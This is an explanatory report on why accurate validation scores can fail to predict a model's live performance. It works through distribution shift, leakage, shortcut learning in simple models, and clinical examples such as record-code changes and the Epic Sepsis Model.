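# Why validation scores can be correct yet fail to predict performance in live use

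## What a validation score measures and what it leaves open

A validation score is a machine learning model's measured performance on labelled examples that its developers kept out of training. Developers use these scores to compare models and to decide when one is ready for release. A score can be accurate and the model can still do badly in live use, because live cases may differ from the ones the developers collected. In a well-known example, a classifier detected pneumonia successfully on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the classifier could combine this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to predict reasonably well without learning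 much about pneumonia.

### Training and held-out data

Supervised learning starts from labelled examples, each of which pairs an input x, such as an X-ray, with a label y, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A training algorithm adjusts the numerical settings of a model f so that its output f(x) matches y on as many examples as possible. The model can use any correlation between input and label that reduces the error, even one found outside the lungs.

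Matching the training examples is weak evidence that a program will handle new ones. As the chapter *Generalization in Classification* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning points out, a program could memorise every training example and still have to guess on a new case. Developers therefore split the collection at random before training and set part of it aside only for scoring. These held-out data come from the same source as the training data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Papers often distinguish a validation set, which developers consult while they are still adjusting the model, from a test set, which they use at the end. This report uses "validation score" for results on either, because both sets come from the original source.

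### Two error rates, one of them measured

The collected examples behave like draws from a probability distribution P(x, y), which specifies how often the collection process produces each pair of input and label. P depends on the world and also on the collectors: which hospitals took part, in which years, with which machines. The cases that the model meets after release, the live data, follow a distribution of their own, Q(x, y). The model has an error rate under each:

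$$\mathrm{err}_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x)\neq y], \qquad \mathrm{err}_Q(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[f(x)\neq y].$$

The left-hand rate is the chance that f gets a fresh case from the original source wrong. The right-hand rate is the chance that it gets a live case wrong, which is what users care about. Developers can compute neither exactly. They can compute the fraction of mistakes on n held-out examples:

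$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when this fraction is a sound estimate of $\mathrm{err}_P$. The held-out examples must be independent of the model and drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. They argue that any conclusion beyond this estimate requires further assumptions and evidence for them.

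Suppose a model labels 9,000 of 10,000 held-out examples correctly. Its accuracy on those examples is exactly 90%. The 90% is uncertain only as an estimate of the model's accuracy on everything the same source could have produced, since another draw of 10,000 would have given a slightly different count. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the variance per example is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error of the average is √(0.09/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 89.4% to 90.6%.

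That interval covers sampling error under P, which comes from the chance selection of examples for the held-out set. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction for tests of language models between "benchmark accuracy", on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", over the wider population of similar questions. It warns that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly over the population. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark, so, like the 90%, it doesn't measure how well a model performs if users ask a different sort of question.

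More held-out data narrow the interval. Its width shrinks with the square root of n, so 40,000 examples at the same accuracy would give 89.7% to 90.3%, and a million would give 89.94% to 90.06%. Q appears nowhere in the calculation, whatever the size of n. One can write

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) = \mathrm{err}_P(f) + \left[\mathrm{err}_Q(f) - \mathrm{err}_P(f)\right],$$

and all the added precision goes into the first term on the right. The bracket might be zero, or negative if live cases are easier. It might also be enormous. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which the inputs keep exactly the same distribution while every label flips, so that all "cats" are now dogs and the reverse. A model with 90% accuracy under P would then have 10% under Q, and no inspection of the inputs would reveal the change. Nobody expects that particular disaster.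 But ruling it out takes an assumption about how Q relates to P, and held-out data from P cannot supply one.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift means any difference between P and Q. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it in the same way, as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. To sort the possibilities, statisticians split the distribution into two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

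P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), read "y given x", describes how likely each label is for a given input. Either factor can change. A change in how common the labels are is easier to describe by factoring the joint distribution as P(y) times P(x | y) instead. The table's examples follow those in Dive into Deep Learning.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
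|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | P(x) | P(y given x) | A cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs meets cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat. |
| Label frequency (label shift, prior probability shift) | P(y) | P(x given y) | A disease becomes more common, but patients who have it show the same symptoms as before. |
| Relation between input and label (concept shift) | P(y given x) | P(x), in the simplest case | The same soft drink goes by a different name in another part of the United States. |

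The kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people have a symptom. If a tenth of all patients are sick, 31% of those with the symptom have the disease. If half are sick, 80% do. Changing only the frequency of the disease also changes the probability of the label (disease) given the input (symptom). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) finds that one case can also meet the conditions for both input shift and label-frequency shift, and adds a condition to distinguish them.

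Whether P(y | x) is stable also depends on what counts as the input. Geirhos and colleagues discuss image classifiers that fail on a cow at the beach because most cows in the training pictures stood on grass. If the input is the whole picture, only P(x) has shifted, since any person would still label the animal a cow. But for a model that relies on the grass, the relation between that feature and the label has changed. The model can therefore fail even when its developer has good reason to think that P(y | x) is stable.

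### Wrong scores, and right scores about the wrong distribution

Sometimes a model performs worse after release than its validation score suggested because the score was wrong. A common cause is leakage, in which information about the held-out answers reaches the model during training. Duplicates can cause this. If one scan of a patient is in the training data and another is in the held-out data, the model can succeed by recognising the patient. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gathered 20 papers from 17 fields that documented errors of method affecting a total of 329 studies, and found leakage in every field. The paper treats its count as a lower bound. Leakage also occurs in language models when benchmark questions end up in the training text. To prevent this, a new NIST programme scores models on datasets that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's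 *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026).

Repeated use of the same held-out data can also make a score less reliable. If developers test 20 models and attach a 95% interval to each score, they should expect one interval to miss the true value. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be 64%, and the model with the best score is a likely candidate. Tuning makes this worse because developers who have seen earlier results choose the next model partly to suit the held-out examples. Dive into Deep Learning calls this adaptive overfitting, but adds that the theoretical worst cases may overstate the problem in ordinary practice.

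There is a simple test for scores of this sort, at least in principle. Draw a new set of examples from the original source, let nobody touch it, and score the model again. If duplicates or tuning had inflated the 90%, the new score should come out lower. If it comes out at about 90% again, the old score was right about P and any trouble lies with Q. Scores that would pass this test are the only ones at issue from here on. (The 2022 leakage paper uses a broader definition, which takes in any misleading correlation that arises from how people collected the data. A fresh draw would reproduce many of those, so they belong with the shortcuts below.)

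Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy men was hard to get, so the company collected it from university students. According to the book, a classifier could separate the students from the patients almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and much else unrelated to the disease. Testing more students and patients would have confirmed the high score, but the healthy and sick men tested in live use would not have differed in those ways.

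*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) measured an effect of this kind. Its model uses numerical descriptions of a mathematical problem to predict how likely one search algorithm is to beat another. Both algorithms use only the information about which of two candidate solutions is better, so stretching the scale of values unevenly while keeping their order changes the descriptions but not the algorithms' behaviour. On test problems in their original form, the model reached an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On stretched versions of the same problems, with the same right answers, its score fell to 0.23. A model that used only descriptions unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both. The 0.85 was a correct result for the original problems, but part of it came from information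 that has no bearing on how the algorithms behave. Because the stretching was random and artificial, the experiment does not show how often problems in practice would differ in this way.

### What counts as a shortcut

Researchers call the features behind such results shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues, who did much to popularize the term, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They used the term to bring together work on dataset bias, covariate shift and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The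 network does very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement but drops to random guessing when the positions no longer follow that pattern, because it learned to classify by location. A rule based on shape would also have solved the held-out pictures, as would one that counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Tests drawn only from the original source cannot distinguish these rules.

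Later authors have not settled on one definition of a shortcut, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) complain about this in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. The correlations that shortcuts exploit are usually called "spurious". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, classified 287 papers by their reasons for using that word, and some papers gave more than one. Failure to generalise was cited in 44% of papers, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harm in 28% and unlikeness to human judgement in 18%. Only 4% meant that the correlation was not causal, which is the meaning of "spurious" in statistics.

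The causal definition of a spurious correlation is the tidiest, but it covers many correlations that are dependable. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, starts from features that often occur with a class but neither cause it nor result from it. Bell and Wang give the tides as an example of a dependable non-causal correlation. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict one from the other fairly well although neither causes the other. There is no special reason to distrust a score that depends on a correlation like that.

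Other papers define shortcuts by what the designers intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) calls a correlation spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this idea to models that follow language instructions. The intended policy acts on the instruction and the visual information needed for the task, while a shortcut policy uses an irrelevant visual cue in place of the instruction. This definition captures what designers complain about, but it makes whether a correlation is spurious depend on what they want. Steinmann and colleagues accept that if someone wanted to classify birds by habitat, the water in the background would become the relevant feature and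 the bird itself the spurious one. The designers' intention also doesn't determine whether a correlation will last. Even if they consider the background irrelevant, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, in the world as well as in the dataset.

The third approach defines spurious correlations by their instability. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) write in *The Clever Hans Mirage* that these correlations are called "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world data shift. Tanaka and colleagues define the term more precisely. They call a feature spurious if, beyond what the core features provide, it adds information about the label under the training distribution but none under the deployment distribution. Of the three approaches, this one bears most directly on whether a score will carry over to live use. Bell and Wang note a weakness, which is that authors rarely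 specify which other distributions they mean. Every correlation fails under some distribution, so without a limit every feature would be a shortcut. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a single deployment distribution, but nobody has seen that distribution at the time of release.

From here on, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data through a relationship that need not hold elsewhere. This weakens the verb in the instability definition to "need not", which means that nothing in the task itself keeps the relationship in place. For example, a hospital could move its metal token without changing how its patients' lungs look. A feature can be a shortcut even if the relationship never fails. If the definition required failure, "shortcuts fail in live use" would be true by definition, but developers need to find out whether it is true. The boundary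 between shortcuts and the intended signal, the feature that the designers wanted the model to use, is not sharp, because even the intended signal can lose its meaning if doctors redefine the disease.

A shortcut in this sense is a property of the data, and a model may use it heavily or hardly at all. The model's reliance on the shortcut is how much its output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. The shortcut's persistence is whether the correlation continues to hold in live data. The harm a shortcut does after release depends on both reliance and persistence.

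## When relying on a shortcut causes failure and when it does not

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes how reliance on a shortcut and the shortcut's persistence combine in a simple model with one label and two signals. In the title, "OOD" means out-of-distribution, and a "family" is a source of data, such as one hospital. In this model, the outcome in live use depends on how reliable the intended signal is, how reliable the shortcut is in the training data, and how reliable the shortcut is in live use.

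### A model with two signals

The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One could read +1 as "pneumonia" and −1 as "no pneumonia". The inputs are also +1 or −1. Z is the intended signal, such as a sign of disease in the lungs, and S is the shortcut, such as a hospital's metal token. They match the label with probabilities

$$\Pr(Z=Y)=\frac{1+\gamma}{2},\qquad \Pr(S=Y)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

γ and ρ are the two signals' correlations with the label. A value of 1 means the signal is always right, 0 means it is no better than chance, and −1 means it is always wrong. Given the label, the two signals' errors are independent. In the model, γ is the same everywhere, but ρ can differ between the training source, which also supplies the held-out data (ρ_train), and live use (ρ_live).

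Li's simulations use γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, which makes the intended signal right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut right 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 cases from the training source, one would expect:

| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended signal right | 6,975 | 775 |
| Intended signal wrong | 2,025 | 225 |

The signals disagree in 2,800 cases, and the shortcut is right in 2,025 of those, or 72%. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time. So the best rule for these two inputs is to always output S, which gives 90% accuracy. A training algorithm that learns this rule is working correctly, and a validation score of about 90% is correct.

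### When training puts weight on the shortcut

Logistic regression, a standard method for classification, computes a score w_Z Z + w_S S and outputs its sign. Training adjusts the two weights to reduce the loss, which is the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = Y(w_Z Z + w_S S) is the margin. When the answer is right, the margin is positive and grows with the model's confidence. The loss falls as the margin grows, so even a model with no errors can reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

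Suppose all the weight is on Z, and w_S then rises slightly from zero. The margin goes up in every case where the shortcut is right and down where it is wrong. Because the two signals err independently, the slope of the average loss L is

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_S}\right|_{w_S=0} = -\rho_{\text{train}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-w_Z\,YZ)\right],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Since σ is always positive, the loss falls whenever ρ_train is above 0. This is true even if the intended signal is perfect, the case Li works out. Even a weakly correlated shortcut will get some weight, so it is unsurprising to find that a trained model gives a shortcut positive weight.

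### When the model follows the shortcut

A model can give S a positive weight without changing any of its answers. If both weights are positive, the signal with the larger weight determines the predicted label whenever the two signals disagree. The label therefore depends only on that signal, even though the score depends on both.

To find out which weight ends up larger, take any weights with w_Z above w_S and swap them. Where the signals agree, the loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so nothing changes. Where they disagree, the margin is d = w_Z − w_S if the intended signal is right and −d if the shortcut is right. Swapping the weights exchanges those two margins. Since log(1 + e^d) − log(1 + e^(−d)) = d, the swap lowers the average loss by

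$$(0.2025-0.0775)\,d = 0.125\,d,\qquad\text{or in general}\qquad \frac{\rho_{\text{train}}-\gamma}{2}\,d.$$

Ridge regularisation adds a penalty of (λ/2)(w_Z² + w_S²) to keep the weights small, and the swap leaves this penalty unchanged. So when ρ_train is above γ, weights that favour the intended signal cannot be optimal. Li also rules out a tie and proves that, in this case, ridge-regularised logistic regression outputs S for every input, for any positive λ. If ρ_train is below γ, the model outputs Z instead.

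With a negligible penalty, the weights in the example are 1.24 for Z, the intended signal, and 2.20 for S, the shortcut. Z changes the model's confidence, which is 97% when the signals agree and 72% when they don't, but the answer always follows S.

A noiseless intended signal (γ = 1) prevents this outcome, because ρ_train cannot exceed 1. Li's proof for this case uses two margins: u = w_Z + w_S, for cases where the shortcut is right, and v = w_Z − w_S, for cases where it is wrong. The quantity to minimise splits into two independent parts:

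$$\frac{1+\rho_{\text{train}}}{2}\log(1+e^{-u})+\frac{\lambda}{4}u^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-\rho_{\text{train}}}{2}\log(1+e^{-v})+\frac{\lambda}{4}v^2.$$

Each part slopes downwards at zero, so the best u and v are both positive, and a positive v means that w_Z is larger than w_S. If Z is never wrong, the shortcut S is wrong whenever the two disagree, so following S over Z doesn't lower the loss on any training example.

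The shortcut still gets some weight because it is right more often than wrong in training, which makes the best u larger than the best v. At ρ_train = 0.80 and λ = 0.1, for example, the weights are 1.36 for Z and 0.69 for S. The margin is then 2.05 when the shortcut is right and 0.67 when it is wrong. The model is less confident when the shortcut is wrong, but its answer is still correct, even if the shortcut is wrong in every live case. The proof depends on the penalty because without it the weights could grow without limit on noiseless data, and there would be no optimum.

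### When live use suffers

A model that outputs S has a live accuracy of (1 + ρ_live)/2, and one that outputs Z has an accuracy of (1 + γ)/2 everywhere. Following the shortcut therefore lowers live accuracy only if ρ_live is below γ, in which case the loss is (γ − ρ_live)/2. The table shows what happens to the model from the example as ρ_live changes.

| ρ_live | Live accuracy | Change from the 90% score | Compared with the intended signal (77.5%) |
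|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | none | 12.5 points better |
| 0.70 | 85% | 5 points lower | 7.5 points better |
| 0.55 | 77.5% | 12.5 points lower | equal |
| 0 | 50% | 40 points lower | 27.5 points worse |
| −0.30 | 35% | 55 points lower | 42.5 points worse |

At 0.70, the validation score overstates live accuracy by 5 points, but a model that ignored the shortcut would have done 7.5 points worse. A live result below the validation score is therefore weak evidence that using the shortcut was a mistake. At −0.30, the same model, with the same validation score, does worse than chance. Live data could distinguish these cases. Unlabeled data would show how often the two signals disagree, and labels would show which one is right when they do.

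These results assume unlimited training data. Li also ran the example on finite samples, with 15 sample sizes from 20 to 600 and 1,400 repetitions at each size. The same trained models were used in both live settings. Their error rose towards the predicted failure at ρ_live = −0.30, but stayed below that of the intended signal at 0.70. A companion result covers a simpler learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on n examples. It picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ_train − γ)²/8), which is 54% for 100 examples and 99% for 600. Collecting more data from the same source only makes the choice of the shortcut more certain.

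The simulation confirms the algebra, but Li does not offer it as evidence about real datasets. The model is binary and linear, and its signals err independently. The swap argument works without independence, because the share of cases where only S is right, minus the share where only Z is right, always equals S's accuracy minus Z's. The initial pull does depend on independence, because a shortcut that copied the intended signal with some errors added would correlate with the label but add no information beyond that signal.

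The larger worry is that two clean binary inputs are very unlike an X-ray. Real inputs have many dimensions on different scales, much of their content is noise that a model can memorise, and the intended signal may be hard to extract. The condition for following the shortcut depends on these properties, but the condition for live harm doesn't, because it only compares the accuracies of two rules.

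### Why training picks up shortcuts it does not need

The noiseless result is hard to reconcile with how image classifiers behave. They still use the background, even though an animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) tries to explain why. Its simplest case is essentially Li's noiseless model, with four points, one for each combination of signal and shortcut. On these points, the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a margin of at least 1, ignores the shortcut completely. The paper then identifies two things that the four points leave out.

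One is what the paper calls geometric skew. In real images the intended signal is spread over many dimensions, and in tests on two standard image collections, a classifier needed larger weights to separate more images. The paper does not explain why, but suggests that larger samples may contain more of the rare, difficult images. Suppose most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier could separate all the animals by shape, but this takes large weights. Using the background for the majority and shape only for the few exceptions takes smaller weights. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, so it uses the background.

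The paper bounds the weight a model gives to a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything. The shortcut's weight is then at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. At r = 0.04 it is at least 0.6, so reversing the shortcut reduces each margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify examples that had a margin of 1. As the correlation weakens, exceptions become more common, r approaches 1 and the shortcut's weight approaches zero. Nagarajan and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits with an added "background colour" whose relation to the label they reversed at test time. Accuracy was lower when the correlation in training had been stronger.

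The other cause, statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. At first every example has about the same loss, so the shortcut's weight grows in proportion to how often the shortcut is right minus how often it is wrong, which is 0.8 for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. Later steps could undo this growth, but they shrink as the loss falls. The shortcut's influence relative to the intended signal therefore declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Increasing t from a thousand to a million would only halve it.

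To isolate this effect, researchers made two versions of each image in a set, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that opposed it. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so the geometry of the data stayed the same, but neural networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

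Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found a more severe failure in a linear model. Their data had a perfect signal of size 1, a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 dimensions of random noise. The model got all 1,000 training examples right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the rest.

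Ridge regularisation did not prevent the failure. In a version with more noise dimensions, the penalty that the paper highlights brought test accuracy to only about 50%, and larger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. This doesn't contradict Li's theorem, which assumes that there is no noise to memorise and that both signals are the same size. The penalty falls on weights, and a shortcut ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on the units of the inputs. In Li's noiseless model, if the shortcut S is multiplied by 10, its contribution to the score approaches 80 times that of the perfect signal as the penalty grows.

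Puli and colleagues report about 90% accuracy on new cases where the shortcut is right and about 30% where it is wrong. That works out at roughly 84% on fresh data from the original source, where a model using only the perfect signal would score 100%. Validation scores could in principle show that this model is inferior, provided that somebody had trained a better one to compare it with. In the two-signal example, by contrast, no model could score higher than the shortcut model.

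Puli and colleagues blame the preference for large margins. When they replaced the usual loss with versions that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough, the linear model reached 100% on the shifted test data. However, Lim, Kim and Moon argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) that margins are only part of the explanation. They analysed linear networks on clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. The networks learn the features of the larger clusters faster. Those features also keep more influence after training, because the examples within each cluster vary, and this can persist even with a penalty on large margins. A preference for large margins can therefore be enough to make a model rely on a shortcut, but removing that preference may not solve the problem.

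Nonlinear networks can follow a shortcut that is less accurate than the intended signal, although Li's threshold would rule this out. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, which they call availability. In one set of experiments, the intended feature alone predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut alone 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times stronger. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. In artificial images, making the shortcut object larger was enough to produce the same bias in a standard image network. Backgrounds usually take up more of a picture than the objects in front of them, which could explain why classifiers use backgrounds so readily.

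Linear models showed relatively little of this bias, which seems to conflict with the failure Puli and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues built their inputs from the two features alone, with no separate noise for a model to memorise.

Relying on a shortcut can also cause failure when the intended signal is noiseless but more complicated than the shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small nonlinear network trained on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn the combination, while the shortcut is a single input. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, growth in the shortcut's weight then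 suppresses learning of the intended signal. Accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut is right and to 0% where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the combination if there were no shortcut.

The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the combination and classified both groups correctly. Some of its units still responded to the shortcut, while others responded to the intended signal.

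Whether a network relies on a shortcut also depends on how it is trained. Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one behind the two-signal model) treat training examples as players in a game, each pushing the network towards the intended signal or the shortcut. In their analysis, computing each training step from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the intended signal. The analysis makes the strong assumption that separate parts of the network already handle the two features. But in their experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

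Tuning a model for the best validation score can still leave it relying on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression with a shortcut that is related to the label only through the intended signal, such as a blue background in pictures of boats. To measure reliance, they replaced the boat with an unrelated object, kept the background, and checked whether the output still varied with the original label. Without regularisation, the average reliance was zero. A ridge penalty made it positive, because the penalty discourages putting all the weight on the intended signal, and the shortcut can make up for some of what is lost.

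Developers usually choose the penalty strength that gives the lowest held-out error. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, at the strength with the lowest expected error on data from the training source, the model relies on the background and would rely on it more if the penalty were slightly stronger. A slightly weaker penalty would reduce this reliance but worsen the validation score.

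## How a shortcut loses its meaning in operation

In the two-signal model, the harm from following a shortcut depends on ρ_live, the shortcut's correlation with the label in live use. This correlation is an input to the model. In practice, a shortcut predicts the label because of some circumstance, such as the ward a patient is on or the reason somebody typed a search, and it can stop predicting it when that circumstance changes.

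Write S for the shortcut, Y for the label and c for the circumstance. Then

$$P(Y \mid S)=\sum_c P(Y\mid S,c)\,P(c\mid S).$$

How reliably a shortcut predicts a label depends on two factors. The first is how likely the label is when the shortcut appears in a particular circumstance, and the second is how often the shortcut occurs with that circumstance. A model given the shortcut but not the circumstance can learn only the combined effect of both factors across circumstances, and either factor can change after release.

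### A mark on a scan

Imagine a hospital where some X-rays carry the mark "portable" because staff took them at the bedside with a mobile machine. Of the marked scans, 90% come from intensive care, where 60% of patients are ill with pneumonia. The rest come from ordinary wards, where 5% are. Within either department, marked and unmarked scans are equally likely to come from an ill patient. The mark still predicts illness, because it is a clue to the department:

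$$0.9\times 0.60+0.1\times 0.05=0.545.$$

Now the hospital buys mobile machines for its wards. Intensive care carries on as before, with 900 marked scans a month, 540 of them from ill patients. The wards used to produce 100 marked scans a month and now produce 3,600, of which 180 come from ill patients. Intensive care's share of the marked scans falls to 20%, and the mark now means

$$0.2\times 0.60+0.8\times 0.05=0.16.$$

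A model that learned the old rate predicts about 2,450 ill patients among the 4,500 marked scans, but there are 720. Neither the disease nor the mark has changed, and the mark still correctly shows that a mobile machine took the scan.

If q is the share of marked scans that come from intensive care, the chance of illness given the mark is 0.05 + 0.55q. The held-out data come from a time when q was 0.9, so in those data the chance is still 54.5%.

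The pneumonia rate within a department can also change. Suppose intensive care starts taking many surgical patients for observation, so that only 30% of its patients have pneumonia. With q still at 0.9, the mark then indicates a 27.5% chance of pneumonia. A model that also took the department as an input would have handled the new machines, but not the new admissions policy.

### New codes for the same patients

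Sometimes record-keeping changes while the patients stay the same. In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive care record system. The code for heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045, and the other measurements also got new codes. A model that had learned to predict survival from item 211 no longer received any values for it.

The public version of the hospital's data hides the dates of care, but Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) got access to the years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. They trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. The models used data from the first 24 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the patient would die there. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC between the first test year and any later one. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient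 who died as higher-risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Largest fall with raw codes | Largest fall with codes grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (similar, built for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For the last column, experts sorted 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate codes became "heart rate". The grouping changed nothing about the patients or their outcomes, yet it removed most of the loss for three of the four models, which is good evidence that the codes were the main problem. The researchers also retrained these models every year on all earlier records, but most still did not recover quickly.

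Heart rate is part of the intended signal rather than a shortcut, but a model that uses it still depends on the record system that supplies it. A random split hides this dependence because it puts records from both systems into the training data and the held-out data. The random forest scored 0.82 on such a split, but averaged 0.76 when the researchers tested it year by year.

A larger change came in October 2015, when the United States switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, which has about five times as many. Official tables translate one into the other, but Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, report that 27% of the codes had convoluted translations and 3% had none. In their insurance data, the recorded frequency of chronic ischaemic heart disease roughly doubled after the switch, which is hard to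 explain by a change in patients' health. They trained a model on records up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its AUROC fell rapidly between October and December 2015, after a gradual decline that must have had other causes.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found a similar break in newer records from the Boston hospital. Even after they grouped the codes into broad chapters, the data fell into two clusters of years, before and after the switch. The clusters roughly matched changes in how well models predicted deaths in hospital, though the admission years could be off by one.

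A coding change does not always do this much damage. *Development of Phenotyping Algorithms for the Identification of Organ Transplant Recipients* reports that one model's F-score fell from 0.92 before the switch to 0.89 after it. The F-score combines the share of recipients the model found with the share of its detections that were correct. The study dates the switch to October 2014, a year too early, so its "after" group includes some records in the old codes, and the true fall may be larger. A new disease can also bring new codes. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, the codes that hospitals introduced during the coronavirus pandemic made models trained on earlier codes perform worse, but relationships among the existing codes changed at the same time.

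### Correlations that depend on doctors' decisions

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained models to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use the network on patients. A more readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and the network had probably learned this too.

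*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) recounts that hospitals had a policy of admitting asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk of death below that of other patients. In the formula, S is asthma, Y is death and c is the treatment. Asthma did predict survival, because P(intensive care | asthma) was high. But the model was meant to help decide who needed hospital treatment at all. If doctors had sent asthmatic patients home on its advice, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. Testing the model on held-out patients could not have revealed this problem, because the asthmatic patients among them had received the same intensive care.

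The case is evidence about what the models learned, but it doesn't measure a failure in use because the researchers stopped before one could happen. The same correlation would have been safe in a model that only forecast deaths under the existing policy.

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test of the model at a large academic hospital. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Wong, Otles and colleagues, who published the test in 2021, write that the developer had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

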